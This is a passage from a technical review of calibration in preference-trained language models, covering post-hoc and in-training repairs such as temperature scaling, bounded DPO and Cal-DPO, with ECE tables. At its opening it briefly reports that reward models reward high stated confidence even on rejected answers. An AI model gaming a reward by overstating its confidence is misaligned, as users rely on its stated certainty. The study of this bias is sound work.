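The team traced this to reward models. They took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the answer with the high score, even when labellers had rejected that answer. One of the models with this bias was ArmoRM, which Meng and colleagues used to label SimPO's pairs for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Ordinary chat answers rarely contain numerical scores, so it is unclear how much of the bias carries over to SimPO through these labels.

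A preference for high scores did not always worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues write that PPO degraded calibration, but when Llama-3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, PPO lowered the ECE on four of six datasets. With Mistral-7B, PPO raised the ECE on five of six, by less than 0.02 each time. PPO also tended to improve accuracy, which can offset higher confidence.

### Repairs after training

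Temperature scaling, the simplest repair, divides all the logits by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. If the top answer leads the only alternative by 3 logits, its probability is 0.95, and with T = 2 it drops to 0.82. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with two kinds of further training on 3,000 labelled questions. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability to the wrong options. Calibration-aware fine-tuning, in its basic form, amounts to SFT on the correct letter. Each cell gives the ECE on new questions from the same datasets, then on a different test, ARC-Challenge.

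| Model | Before repair | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Calibration-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu version | 0.195 / 0.121 | 0.113 / 0.068 | 0.190 / 0.101 | 0.024 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.085 | 0.060 / 0.022 | 0.122 / 0.082 | 0.038 / 0.033 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.156 / 0.133 | 0.067 / 0.116 | 0.101 / 0.050 | 0.054 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.132 | 0.080 / 0.099 | 0.187 / 0.112 | 0.065 / 0.042 |

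Fine-tuning improved calibration clearly more than temperature scaling on familiar kinds of question. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did as well for Llama and slightly better for Vicuna, with almost no computation. Fine-tuning preserved chat quality reasonably well. GPT-4 judged the fine-tuned model's answers better than the original's for Llama and OLMo, but not for Vicuna and Mistral.

Xiao and colleagues also argue that a model above a certain accuracy cannot be perfectly calibrated. This limit is doubtful for the ECE used here. A model that is right 83% of the time could have an ECE of zero by giving its top answer a confidence of 0.83 on every question, though its confidence would then not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

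Both repairs need questions with known answers. Without such questions, one could choose the temperature at which the trained model's average confidence matches that of the pre-trained model, which is usually better calibrated. But preference training changes some answers, and in those cases the pre-trained model's confidence refers to a different answer.

The SFT that Xie and colleagues ran can also serve as a repair after preference training. Its effect on accuracy depended on the source of the examples. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on GSM8K's solutions, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%, but when they used the model's own correct solutions, it rose to 94.6%.

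### Repairs during training

Slocum and colleagues change the preference loss itself. Their Soft Preference Learning gives separate weights to the policy and the reference model:

L = −log σ( α · log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)) − β · log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This loss reduces to DPO when α = β, and to the reference-free loss that follows from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning when β = 0. Raising α above β acts like a higher temperature on whole answers. In the earlier example, where 80% of labellers prefer A, the policy produces A 99.9% of the time at α = 0.2 and 80% of the time at α = 1.

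The team tested this on Mistral-7B after SFT, using MMLU and TruthfulQA. DPO made calibration worse than in the starting model, but raising α improved it until it was better than in the starting model. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved slightly. A very high α made the model's writing worse, so the team favours moderate values.

The closest equivalent in SimPO is a larger β. With 80% agreement among labellers, the best gap falls from 1.08 nats per token at β = 2 and γ = 1 to 0.41 at β = 10 and γ = 3, even though the margin γ is larger. This result comes from the equation for the best gap and would need testing on real models.

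Bounded DPO, from Huang and colleagues, caps the reward gap directly in the loss, so a pair stops contributing to training once its gap reaches the cap. The cap is lower when the reference model has low confidence in its first token. After one pass through the data, the method kept Mistral-7B's ECE at 0.361, close to the starting model's 0.357. It made more difference in long runs. After ten passes, DPO had an ECE of 0.410 and an accuracy of 42.9%, while bounded DPO had 0.363 and 47.6%.

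In a smaller test with 2,000 questions, a fixed cap worked nearly as well as the variable one. The ECE was 0.360 with DPO, 0.343 with the fixed cap and between 0.336 and 0.345 with the variable cap. This is useful for SimPO because a fixed cap needs no reference model. SLIME, the reference-free loss that stops widening the gap at 1.5 nats per token, includes a similar cap, though its developers did not design it for calibration.

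For stated confidence, Leng and colleagues correct the reward. Their first method trains the reward model on copies of the same answer with different scores, so that it prefers a high score on a chosen answer and a low score on a rejected one. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during PPO to

r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where r̂ is the reward for the answer without its score, r̄ is a running average of such rewards and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If r̄ is 1, an answer worth 1.5 earns 1.9 with a stated confidence of 0.9 and only 1.1 with a confidence of 0.1. For an answer worth 0.5, the high score earns 0.1 and the low score 0.9.

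When Llama-3-8B answered CommonsenseQA questions directly, its ECE was 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with the corrected reward model and 0.046 with the adjusted reward. The AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.58 in all three cases. The models had learned to state lower scores overall, but the scores still barely separated correct answers from wrong ones.

Leng and colleagues extend the first method to DPO by adding pairs that differ only in the stated score. SimPO could use the same pairs. If the two scores have the same number of tokens, the upward and downward pushes on the shared answer's probability cancel, so training changes only the score.

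*Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) calls an implicit reward calibrated when it has the same scale as the true reward, and distinguishes this from matching confidence to accuracy. The method adds two squared penalties to a DPO-type loss, which pull the chosen answer's log-ratio towards 1/(2β) and the rejected answer's towards −1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the targets are 5 nats above and 5 nats below the reference model. The penalties counteract the fall in the chosen answer's probability that often occurs in preference training, but they don't restrain overconfidence on short factual answers. A chosen answer that starts with a probability of 50% can gain at most 0.69 nats, well short of the target, so the penalty keeps pushing it towards certainty, whether or not it is true.
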